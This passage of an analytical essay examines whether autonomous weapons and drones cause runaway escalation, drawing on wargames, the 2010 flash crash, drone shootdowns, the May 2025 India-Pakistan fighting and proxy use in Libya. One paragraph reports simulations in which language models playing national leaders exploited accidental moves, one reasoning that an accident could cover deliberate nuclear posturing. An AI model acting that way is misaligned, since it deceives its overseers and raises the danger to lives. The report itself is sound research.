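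Cyber operations have no flight time, and software costs almost nothing to copy. The Sasakawa analysis argues that defenders will have to let software act without human approval because waiting for it would cause critical delays. But most automatic defences block traffic or disconnect a computer rather than attack anyone. A state that wants its software to strike back usually needs to have already prepared a way into the enemy's network, so it cannot simply answer every attack with one 50% larger. The exchange would be most dangerous if a counterattack accidentally reached a network that also carried warnings of nuclear attack.

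A runaway exchange is much less plausible where people must order each attack and the weapons take a long time to prepare or arrive. Most fighting between armoured divisions, bomber forces and distant fleets meets both conditions. Governments can still escalate such conflicts disastrously, but they have time to talk before the next move.

### The stock market crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. According to an inquiry by two US market regulators, prices were already falling when an investment fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tracked an index of large American companies. The fund's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

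High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Prices fell sharply because few others wanted to buy.

At 2:45:28, software at the exchange for these contracts paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving strangely. This left so few offers that some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

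CNAS's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) notes that markets now have rules to keep such interactions from having a significant impact. Trading in a large American company's shares generally pauses for five minutes if the price moves 5% from its recent average and stays at that limit for 15 seconds. If the main index falls 7% in a day, trading in all shares normally stops for 15 minutes. These halts give people time to check whether prices reflect real news.

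The crash is good evidence that programs can interact in harmful ways even when each follows its owner's instructions. It is much weaker evidence about how likely this is in war, and the comparison overstates the risk in some ways and understates it in others.

Battlefields have no circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges, as Foreign Policy (2018) points out. An exchange runs the computers that match buyers with sellers, so it can stop all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards. No authority can halt two armies this way or reverse the deaths they cause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law therefore argues that, without a way to halt all sides, a person in the loop may merely delay escalation. That goes too far for purely reactive systems, which one side can quiet by ceasing to respond, but it is a fair description once each side fears that the other will continue.

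In other respects the market was more prone to runaway escalation than a battlefield would be. Traders can send thousands of orders a second, while ammunition and flight time limit how fast weapons can be used. The programs that stopped trading made the crash worse by removing buyers, whereas a weapon that stops firing usually reduces the fighting.

Deception is a reason to expect worse outcomes in war than in markets. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to charges that included misleading other traders by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He had done this on the day of the 2010 flash crash, although experts dispute how much it contributed. This kind of deception is a crime in markets, but armies are expected to deceive enemy sensors. If B learns which movements make A's drones launch, it may provoke a launch deliberately and trigger a larger response than it intended.

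### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, includes a wargame about conflict at machine speed. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong explained that the researchers wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

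The Sasakawa analysis reports that China's first move was to declare that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to fully autonomous. China watched the exercise but took no other action.

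Next, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then escalated, using submarines, AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew on board.

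Those were the first human deaths in the game. The researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but Wong said the deaths "really raised the temperature". China fired a large salvo of missiles at the allied fleets near the islands. Despite their missile defences, the fleets suffered damage and casualties. They withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

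China left many decisions to AI but still had people on many of its ships and submarines, while the allies kept more decisions with people and sent more uncrewed craft. RAND considered the allied combination less likely to cause escalation, because people could intervene and an attack on an uncrewed craft killed no one. However, it left the allies reacting to China's moves, a military disadvantage that a commander might find hard to accept.

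RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It reasoned that machines decide too fast for people to step in when something unforeseen happens, and Wong said that the machines escalated in ways people had not expected and could not manage. The moves in the Sasakawa account are better evidence of surprise than of the effects of speed. China's AI chose a blockade that the Americans did not understand, and China may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed craft. But the allies sank the submarine deliberately, and China fired its salvo in retaliation. Apart from the missile defences, no step clearly involved machines responding to each other within seconds. The game is therefore better evidence for inadvertent escalation between governments that use AI than for a runaway exchange between machines.

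### Autonomy settings as a signal

RAND's players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to show resolve. As with pre-delegation, this makes the threat to fire more believable. If the allied ships will fire automatically at anything that threatens them, China can't hope that a captain will hesitate.

The signal is seriously weakened because rivals can't see each other's software settings. China may think the allies are bluffing if they announce theirs, but if they stay silent, they accept the risk of an automatic mistake without deterring anybody. In the game, China did not back down when the allies switched their defences to full autonomy, although this one reaction can't show how a real government would respond. RAND also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A government visibly shows its resolve when it sends sailors into danger.

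### What the wargames can and cannot show

A single game cannot show how likely escalation is. RAND played its game once and it escalated, a result compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true escalation rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. Even this range assumes that the game resembles a random real crisis, but the researchers designed it to explore escalation and opened it with a threat by China. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended further games.

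More repetitions would help only if researchers also varied the design. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe three small wargames in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The states avoided war in the first game, and again in the second, when one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the researchers instead told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson contrast this with a study by Kenneth Payne in which 95% of simulations included tactical nuclear use. They suspect that the objectives in a game may matter more than the models' own tendencies, but they accept that a few runs cannot settle the question. The games show how far one instruction might change the outcome, but the players were language models making strategy, so we cannot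 infer from them how drones would interact.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another American think tank, reports evidence against the idea that AI makes crises more escalatory. In 2023, CSIS researchers ran two exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They randomly divided the players into two groups and told only one group how much AI a nuclear-armed rival used. In the opening crisis, the groups' choices did not differ significantly, and more than 60% of the players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and military moves.

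CSIS rightly criticizes writers for asserting the danger of flash wars without testing it, but its own exercise did not test it either. The researchers scripted the rival's moves in advance, so the two sides could not keep reacting to each other. They also varied what players knew about the rival's AI rather than how fast anyone's weapons responded. The sample was so small that if the groups were about equal in size and the true rates of some aggressive choice were 30% and 60%, the experiment would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

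CSIS also argues that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. That is probably true, but a runaway exchange can happen even if none does. In the border example, both presidents could keep every strategic decision for themselves while a local commander's drones reacted to the enemy's.

### The closest cases on record

Horowitz and colleagues know of no accidental war, and they write that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation. This is reassuring about how governments behave when they have time to respond, but a runaway exchange between autonomous systems would take that time away.

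The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes a real cycle of action and reaction on 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and bombed the airbase it came from. Syrian air defences then shot down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and other military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. The Forge presents this as uncontrolled escalation, partly because Iran would probably not have risked sending a crewed aircraft. But Israeli leaders chose to retaliate, and hours passed between the drone's flight and the last strikes, so Russia had time to act.

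The autonomous attacks in Ukraine do not show how opposing autonomous systems respond to each other. At Zaporizhzhia, Russia's drones attacked a fixed site, and nobody has reported a Ukrainian system launching weapons in response.

The absence of runaway exchanges so far is weak evidence of safety because there have been few chances for one to happen. Scharre says warships have had automatic air defence modes since at least the 1980s, but crews have rarely used them in conflict. He thinks machine-speed fighting along a whole front may be several decades away. A local version needs only two opposing armies whose interceptor drones launch automatically at anything that comes near.

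## How leaders respond after an uncrewed weapon is lost or misfires

If two sides' drones destroy each other along a border, people still have to decide what to do next, as they do after much smaller incidents. A government that has lost an uncrewed weapon must decide whether to retaliate. If its weapon has killed foreigners by mistake, their government makes that decision, and the government at fault can only try to influence it.

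### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia publicly ignored the incident and did not visibly retaliate. A month later, Turkey shot down a Russian jet with two people on board, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) attributes the difference to "remote-controlled restraint". According to this theory, leaders retaliate less after losing a drone because it is a smaller loss for the state than a crewed aircraft and makes them less angry.

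The two incidents also differed in other ways. One of the jet's crew died, and so did a Russian marine in the rescue attempt. The jet was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in six weeks, which may have made the loss harder to overlook. Russia could ignore the drone more easily because it never had to admit owning it.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that cost $130 million, more than a new fighter jet. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but then called them off, saying the expected deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone", Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The price of the aircraft seems to have mattered much less than whether anyone was in it.

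But losing a crew does not always lead to strikes. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people on board. The United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack.

### Seven teams and one missile

To isolate the effect of the crew, Lin-Greenberg ran the same fictional crisis with seven teams at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017 (*Game of Drones*, 2019). Lin-Greenberg randomly assigned the 28 participants, who all had military experience, to teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander.

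In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

| Recommendation | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
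|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Sending forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or shows of force instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one officer asked. They still wanted to deter another attack, and several players worried that doing nothing would make the United States look weak. One team planned to send fighter escorts with future drones and threatened to use force if Katunia fired again. But most players thought immediate strikes were too likely to provoke Katunia. In a team that had lost a crew, an army colonel said, "The gloves are off." The teams that had lost crews still chose their targets carefully to avoid a larger war.

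Seven teams is a small sample, and Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical significance. But if three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be exactly the teams with crewed aircraft is one in 35, or about 3%. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference, though we can infer little about its size. Zero strikes in the four games with uncrewed aircraft is compatible with a true rate of up to 60% at the 95% confidence level.

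Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey. They chose from five increasingly strong responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. The survey also tested whether a crew's presence mattered when no one died, which the games could not do because everyone on the crewed aircraft died. Officers still favoured stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft when the pilot had been captured or rescued.

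Both studies tested American military personnel, who advise on such decisions but do not usually make them. Elected leaders may care more about public anger, which would probably widen the gap between the two responses. The results also may not apply to a country that has few drones and cannot easily replace them.

### More shootdowns, each less dangerous

If losing a drone rarely leads to retaliation, a government can more safely send one into a dangerous place, and its rival can more safely shoot it down. *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi, 2026) describes a February 2026 talk in which Lin-Greenberg called this a moral hazard effect. He expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. He also mentions another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones.

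Both effects may have been at work in 2019. An Iranian commander said after the shootdown that Iran had chosen not to fire at a crewed American patrol aircraft flying nearby. If that is true, Iran fired at the drone because nobody was on board, and the United States held back for the same reason.

Whether drones make war less likely overall depends on how many more incidents they cause. If each of *n* shootdowns has the same chance *p* of leading to military strikes, and the incidents are independent, then:

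chance of at least one set of strikes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The numbers below are illustrative.

| Aircraft | Shootdowns in ten years | Chance that each leads to strikes | Chance of strikes at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 2 | 10% | 19% |
| Drones | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Drones | 10 | 2% | 18% |
| Drones | 25 | 2% | 40% |

In this example, drones reduce the overall risk until there are about five times as many shootdowns as before. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to know which row is closest to reality. The incidents are also unlikely to be independent of one another. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring a stronger response, particularly if the losses hamper military operations. In RAND's wargame, the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine after China shot down their uncrewed aircraft.

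Lin-Greenberg's games also help answer the objection that drones seem safe only because governments use them when little is at stake. He assigned teams at random to two groups, and both groups faced the same stakes. His own reply is that China flies drones over disputed waters and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic states, but this is a weaker answer.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

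Predators are remotely piloted, as were most of the drones governments had lost when Lin-Greenberg did this research. Leaders' restraint after a loss depends mainly on nobody being on board, so it should apply to autonomous weapons too. Losing a cheap loitering munition might matter even less than losing a Predator, since its owner never expected it to come back.

Restraint also requires somebody to decide. Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour, and some players talked their colleagues out of a stronger response. If nearby weapons automatically attack whatever destroyed the first one, they will do so before anyone can have that discussion.

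The owner may also know less about what happened. In the games, players knew that their drone was unarmed and over friendly territory. A government that lost contact with its weapon an hour before the enemy shot it down may not know whether the weapon had crossed a border or attacked anyone. This uncertainty could make leaders more cautious about retaliating. It could also lead them to deny an intrusion that happened, and the other side would probably take the denial as a lie.

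Wreckage could also be a bigger problem with autonomous weapons. Most teams did not think the Predator's technology was worth a raid, but one officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft they could send special forces or bomb the remains. An autonomous weapon's computer may contain descriptions of the targets it will attack, and an enemy who reads them can learn how to avoid it. The weapon's owner would have a stronger reason to destroy the wreckage, even though players considered such operations escalatory.

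Losing a fleet of drones can do more military harm than losing one reconnaissance drone. A navy that relies on undersea drones to hold a strait, as the American team did in part of the Atlantic Council's wargame, could lose the strait if the drones are destroyed. Its leaders may feel little anger but still have a strong military reason to escalate.

### A misfire near Taiwan

When an autonomous weapon kills people by mistake, the absence of a crew makes no difference to the victims' families or government. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a wargame at Stanford University about such a case. The 214 players, who had backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, worked in 48 teams and played senior American officials advising the president.

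The game takes place in 2026. An American aircraft carrier and its escorts are near the Taiwan Strait. Boats from China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that works with the Chinese navy, are manoeuvring dangerously close to them. Militia members have fired at an American helicopter without hitting anyone. The commander asks for permission to use a new AI system that links all the ships' defences, distinguishes friends from enemies and chooses targets. It can wait for a person to approve each shot, or it can fire by itself, which makes it 25–30% more effective. The president's priorities, in order, are to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

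The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy and its crew's training. Some teams learned that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in testing, others 95–99%. Some had a crew with only basic training on it, others a well-trained crew. The teams then recommended orders, such as holding fire unless fired upon, letting the AI choose targets for a person to approve, or letting it fire by itself. Neither accuracy nor training significantly affected these recommendations.

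This is surprising, because the difference in accuracy was large. In 300 encounters with militia boats, the less accurate version would make 45 to 90 mistakes and the more accurate one 3 to 15. Players may have thought even three mistakes were too many, or they may have distrusted any test result for a system that had never been used in a crisis. With only 48 teams, the experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect.

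In the second part of the game, the president has authorised the system regardless of what the team recommended. After three days and hundreds of incidents, a destroyer linked to the system opens fire on militia boats and causes significant Chinese casualties. People in China treat the dead fishermen as heroes and demand that their government punish the United States. Every team learns that the weapon did not perform as intended.

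The researchers then randomly varied China's behaviour. In one version, China denounced the United States and announced military exercises, but it also called for calm and withdrew its boats. In the other, it claimed the seas around Taiwan as internal waters and moved to control flights to and from the island, while American intelligence reported a secret speech in which Xi Jinping said the time was ripe for reunification. The difference in China's behaviour did significantly affect the teams' choices.

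That result is less surprising, because the versions differed in China's actions as well as its intentions. A government would respond to an attempt to take control of Taiwan's airspace even if no weapon had misfired. The researchers compared accuracy and training with the orders that teams recommended before anyone died, so the findings don't show whether leaders consider a weapon's test record after it has killed people.

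The game also placed the players on the side whose weapon had misfired, so no team had to decide, as China's leaders, whether to believe that the deaths were an accident. No team faced the same deaths after a human error or a deliberate attack, either. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a machine's involvement makes a crisis easier to calm.

### When leaders do not know what the rival's AI does

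A government that receives such an explanation would want to know how much its rival relies on AI, since an automatic misfire is more believable if the weapons are automatic. The CSIS exercises with 29 players, described earlier, tested whether knowing this changes decisions and found no significant difference in the opening crisis. Later in the game, players who knew this and players who did not attacked similar parts of the rival's military network and saw similar risks of nuclear escalation.

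Finding no significant difference among so few players does not show that knowing about the rival's AI has no effect. Suppose that 5 of 14 players who know about it choose a forceful response (36%), as do 7 of 15 who do not (47%). A standard test would find no significant difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the effect of not knowing would run from a fall of about 25 percentage points in forceful responses to a rise of about 47. The result would be compatible with a large calming effect, a very large escalatory one, or none. To show that an effect is absent or small, researchers need enough players to rule out large effects.

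The players also discussed the crisis in groups, so one persuasive person could influence everyone in the room. The 29 players therefore provide less information than 29 people who had each decided alone.

CSIS found one significant difference, in the third round. After the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who did not know about its AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. Some argued they should "escalate to de-escalate", meaning a hard blow would persuade the rival to stop. Players who knew about the AI preferred limited strikes and tried to leave the rival a way out.

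This effect may be real, and it would matter because states usually cannot see each other's software. But CSIS reported at least six comparisons between the groups. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would appear significant at the usual 5% level. The finding is a good reason to run a larger experiment, with separate teams and several levels of AI, before anyone bases plans on it.

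### Blaming the machine

After a misfire, the obvious response for the government responsible for the weapon is to say that the machine caused the attack and nobody ordered it. If the other government believes this, it has less reason to expect another attack and can more easily explain to its public why it is not retaliating. But a state that attacked deliberately could make the same claim.

A simple calculation shows how much such a statement should persuade a rival. Let *a* be the probability the rival gives to an accident before it hears anything, and let *q* be the probability that a deliberate attacker would also claim an accident. If a state whose weapon really misfired always says so, then:

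chance of an accident, given the claim = *a* ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*)

| Belief in an accident before the claim | After words that 80% of deliberate attackers would also use | After a step that only 10% of them would take |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 91% |
| 20% | 24% | 71% |

Words alone change little because a deliberate attacker could say the same thing. A government can be more convincing if it does something that a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as withdrawing the ships involved, grounding every drone of the same type or paying compensation quickly. The last column assumes that a state always takes such a step after a genuine accident. It may not, because withdrawing a defence system in the middle of a crisis leaves crews exposed, and admitting that the system cannot tell a fishing boat from a warship would show the enemy how to defeat it. Turning off automatic fire carries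 less risk but is also less convincing, because the rival cannot see the setting.

The second row of the table probably better resembles a crisis, when each side already suspects the other. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the United States said its crew had made a mistake, but Iran called the attack deliberate. The two governments did not agree on compensation for the families until 1996.

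A more reassuring case came in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, damaging property but killing nobody. Two days later, India blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate. In August, India instead blamed three officers, whom it dismissed after an inquiry found that they had not followed procedures. The missile is not known to have chosen a target, and the countries were not in a crisis at the time. If it had crossed the border on 8 May 2025, the day after India had attacked Pakistan with BrahMos missiles, Pakistan would have had little reason to accept either explanation.

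A government that has threatened a rival with automatic fire, as players did in RAND's wargame, also has a weaker excuse. Even if it did not order the particular attack, it deliberately accepted the risk of one and told its rival so.

If rivals readily accept that an attack was an accident, attackers can exploit that excuse. A state could give a weapon loose limits, send it towards a target the state wants to destroy and express regret afterwards, much as states deny responsibility for armed groups they support. Each suspicious "accident" would then make the next genuine one harder to believe. A victim can reduce this incentive by demanding compensation whether or not the attack was intended, and by considering military retaliation only if there is other evidence of intent. That seems sensible, though it would be politically difficult for a government whose public is mourning the dead.

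Language models playing national leaders have exploited accidents in a similar way. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which the software occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was accidental. One model reasoned that its accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Other studies disagree about how readily such models escalate. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which most models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. In a Taiwan crisis game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct*, the AI played defensively while the human team kept raising the stakes. When Lamparth and colleagues had models simulate teams in the Stanford game, describing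 all the players as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Jensen and colleagues tested eight models and found that they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation, but a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of those prompts. These studies are evidence about the advice a president could receive from such software after a misfire, but not about how often a weapon will misfire.

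### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was the first in which both countries used drones to damage each other. It is the best recent case for asking whether drones replace more dangerous options for the leaders of nuclear-armed states or give them another way to escalate.

On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), India used cruise missiles and reportedly also guided artillery and munitions dropped by drones. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft that day, probably no more than four. Over the next few days both sides launched waves of drones. By 10 May India was striking important air bases and Pakistan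 was firing short-range ballistic missiles. A ceasefire followed the same day, after American diplomacy. Probably fewer than 200 people had died.

There is some evidence that states find drone attacks less alarming than missile strikes. In Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* (2025), Joshua White, a former US official, describes a rough ranking of the weapons used in the fighting. Both sides treated ballistic missiles as the most alarming, cruise missiles as slightly less so, and artillery fire across the disputed line in Kashmir as fairly routine. Drones occupied "a murky middle ground". Officials on both sides claimed that hundreds had flown over four nights, yet neither military reacted with extreme alarm. Indian defences seem to have stopped most of the Pakistani drones, so Pakistan could respond visibly while doing little damage.

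The order of events fits better with drones adding a step to escalation than with drones replacing stronger weapons. India began with cruise missiles, which rank above drones, so drones did not replace them at the start. The drone attacks then led to strikes on air bases and the use of ballistic missiles, so they did not satisfy either side. An article in War on the Rocks makes a related criticism of India's "non-contact warfare", which combines missiles, drones and cyber operations without sending troops across the border. It argues that this approach drifts towards limited, incremental escalation and may amount to "cheap aggression".

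The effect of the drones depends largely on what Pakistan would have done on 8 May without them. If it would have fired ballistic missiles that night, drones delayed a more dangerous exchange by about two days and gave diplomats time to work. If it would only have shot down Indian aircraft, drones kept the fighting going. Nobody outside the Pakistani leadership is likely to know, and the leaders themselves may not have decided. The previous clash, in 2019, was much smaller and involved no exchange of drone attacks, but the two countries' other weapons and India's willingness to retaliate had also changed by 2025. On balance, the evidence slightly favours the view that drones added a step to the escalation.

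The same fighting complicates Lin-Greenberg's theory about crews. India lost crewed aircraft on the first day but did not publicly acknowledge the losses during the fighting, and it said all its pilots were safe. A government can evidently play down the loss of a crewed aircraft too, at least if the crew survives. We cannot tell whether India's later strikes were partly retaliation for the lost aircraft, because India was already attacking Pakistan for other reasons.

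Drones also made it harder to know who had done what. On 8 May India accused Pakistan of sending drones and missiles at three military bases, and Pakistan denied it, according to the BBC's *The first drone war opens a new chapter in India-Pakistan conflict* (2025). White writes that Pakistan's denials of attacks on the night of 8–9 May made it difficult to judge whether India's next strikes were proportionate. Basrur (2025) warns in *The Use of Drones Marks a New Phase in India-Pakistan Hostilities* that drones allow precise, deniable attacks but increase the risk of miscalculation. A denial can help the other side avoid retaliating, as Russia's silence about its drone probably did in 2015. But if the other side retaliates anyway, people who believed the denial will see the retaliation as unprovoked.

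White's main worry for the next crisis is that a drone will disable an important radar or air defence battery. India and Pakistan both sent cheap drones to probe air defences and make the other side use up expensive missiles. A military that loses a radar may think a larger attack is coming, and could respond far out of proportion to the drone's cost. India said on 8 May that it had neutralised an air defence system at Lahore, so something like this may already have happened. Pakistan did not respond with an all-out attack, but that one case is weak evidence of how a country would respond to losing a radar that also gives warning of nuclear missiles.

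Most of the public evidence from these four days concerns uncrewed weapons in general and does not show how many of the drones selected their own targets. Leaders also had hours between attacks and used them. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) discusses three elements of the de-escalation: third parties, confidence-building measures and face-saving accounts. Drones may have helped both governments save face, because each could announce how many it had shot down and neither had to explain a pilot's death.

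## Autonomous weapons in proxy wars

Indian and Pakistani commanders launched their own drones in May 2025, so each government could order its side to stop. A government that arms a proxy, an allied force in someone else's war, may not have that power. If the weapon is autonomous, at least three parties share control over what it attacks. The maker decides what the software can do. The sponsor, the state that supplies the weapon, decides who gets it and what training they receive. The proxy chooses the area, the time and the kind of target.

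### One attack and three parties

| Power | Maker | Sponsor | Local force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Decides whether the weapon can attack without approval | Can insist on approval, or keep its own operators at the controls | Approves each attack, or picks a mode that needs no approval |
| Limit | Decides which targets the software recognises | Chooses the version, the number and the recipient | Sets the area, duration and target type |
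| Supervise | Provides a video link, or doesn't | Can watch only with advisers on the spot or a data feed | Watches while the link works |
| Stop | Provides an abort command, or doesn't | Can cut off supplies, but usually cannot recall a weapon in flight | Can abort while the link works |

Suppose a sponsor gives a militia 200 loitering munitions that can recognise lorries. The sponsor's trainers tell the militia to keep the munitions at least 20 km from the border with a neutral country. The maker also sells a version that cannot cross a stored border line, but the sponsor bought the version without this limit. Three months later, a militia commander sends a munition to search within 10 km of a road junction that is only 6 km from the border, in a mode that lets it attack without human approval. The munition finds a lorry across the border, 8 km from the junction, and kills four of the neutral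 country's soldiers.

Only the militia could have approved this attack or stopped it in flight. The maker could have limited it by making the border line a standard feature, the sponsor by paying for that feature, and the commander by drawing a smaller circle. The sponsor's last good chance came three months earlier, unless it had an adviser at the launch site. The neutral country may still blame the sponsor.

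Small Wars Journal raises the question of whether the engineers, the manufacturer or the commander should answer for an autonomous attack. When a sponsor supplies the weapon, it might also be responsible, and each party can blame another. The case against the commander is strongest here, but the sponsor knew enough about the danger to warn the militia and still bought the version without the safeguard.

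### Why sponsors want distance

E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* describes how states that want to avoid casualties pass the risk to private military companies or local allies. Shipping munitions is also cheaper than deploying an army, and a sponsor that stays hidden can deny its part in an attack.

The same distance weakens the sponsor's control over its ally. With few officers in the country, the sponsor learns late what the ally is doing, often from the ally itself. It also cannot publicly punish a militia for misusing a weapon it denies having supplied. Autonomous weapons may weaken that control further. A fighter jet needs trained pilots and mechanics, so the sponsor's people usually stay with it, whereas a short course could probably teach a militia to launch a small munition that finds its own targets.

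Sponsors keep some leverage because each munition can be used only once. A militia that launches ten a day will use up 200 in 20 days and then need more. Withholding resupply can help a sponsor end a pattern of bad attacks, but it cannot prevent the first one.

### Libya and the Kargu-2

The best-known case comes from Libya's civil war. Turkey backed the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, while the United Arab Emirates, Russia and others backed the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo on the country, wrote that drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down Haftar's retreating forces in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

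The evidence of the transfer is good. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations of the embargo and reported identifying the transfer on 27 May 2020. The government's offensive had begun two months earlier. Al-Monitor (2021) and others placed the attack in March, a more precise date than the panel gave.

The evidence of autonomous targeting is much weaker. The panel listed its sources for the whole account of the fighting together, including confidential military sources, think-tank papers and social media, and cited nothing specific for the claim about programming. It also did not say which weapon hit which convoy, or that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a casebook entry by Rešlová, reprints the views of two specialists who read the passage differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald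 accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but said "we don't necessarily know if it was", and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles had also been used in the battle.

Even a witness might not have been able to tell whether a Kargu-2 was operating autonomously, since it looks the same in either mode. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that taking the weapon apart might not reveal this either. The drones may only have locked on to targets in their video, which would make them more like heat-seeking missiles.

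Turkey denied the claim. Ismail Demir, who then ran its defence procurement agency, said that Turkey could field such a capability but that people controlled the drone's flight to the target and gave the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). He was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedures, which may not have applied if Libyans launched the drones. If Turkish soldiers launched them, his denial is more relevant, but Turkey was then fighting directly rather than through a proxy.

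Statements by STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu drone, do little to clarify how much control operators have. STM says the Kargu works entirely under operator control. But when it announced a newer model that homes in on radio signals, it called the model "fully autonomous" and, a few sentences later, described a test attack "under operator control".

The panel's tables list a Harpy, a weapon that picks its own radar to attack, among transfers to the Tripoli government's side. This less famous entry may be a better example of an autonomous weapon in a proxy war, but the panel named no supplier, and the entry does not record an attack.

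The panel called Turkey's advanced technology "a decisive element" in Haftar's defeat in western Libya. That technology included frigates, air defences, jammers, artillery and larger drones, and Turkish advisers also improved the planning, so nobody can say how much the Kargu-2 contributed. In May 2020 Russia sent more than nine MiG-29 fighters and more than four Su-24 strike aircraft to Haftar's side, which helped produce a new stand-off. The two sides agreed a ceasefire in October. Turkey's intervention as a whole probably led Russia to escalate its own involvement, but the evidence does not connect that decision with autonomous targeting.

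### Iranian-designed drones

Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, usually flies to coordinates that a person enters before launch, and analysts have judged it unable to hit moving targets. The basic model is therefore not an autonomous weapon, though journalists often call it a loitering munition.

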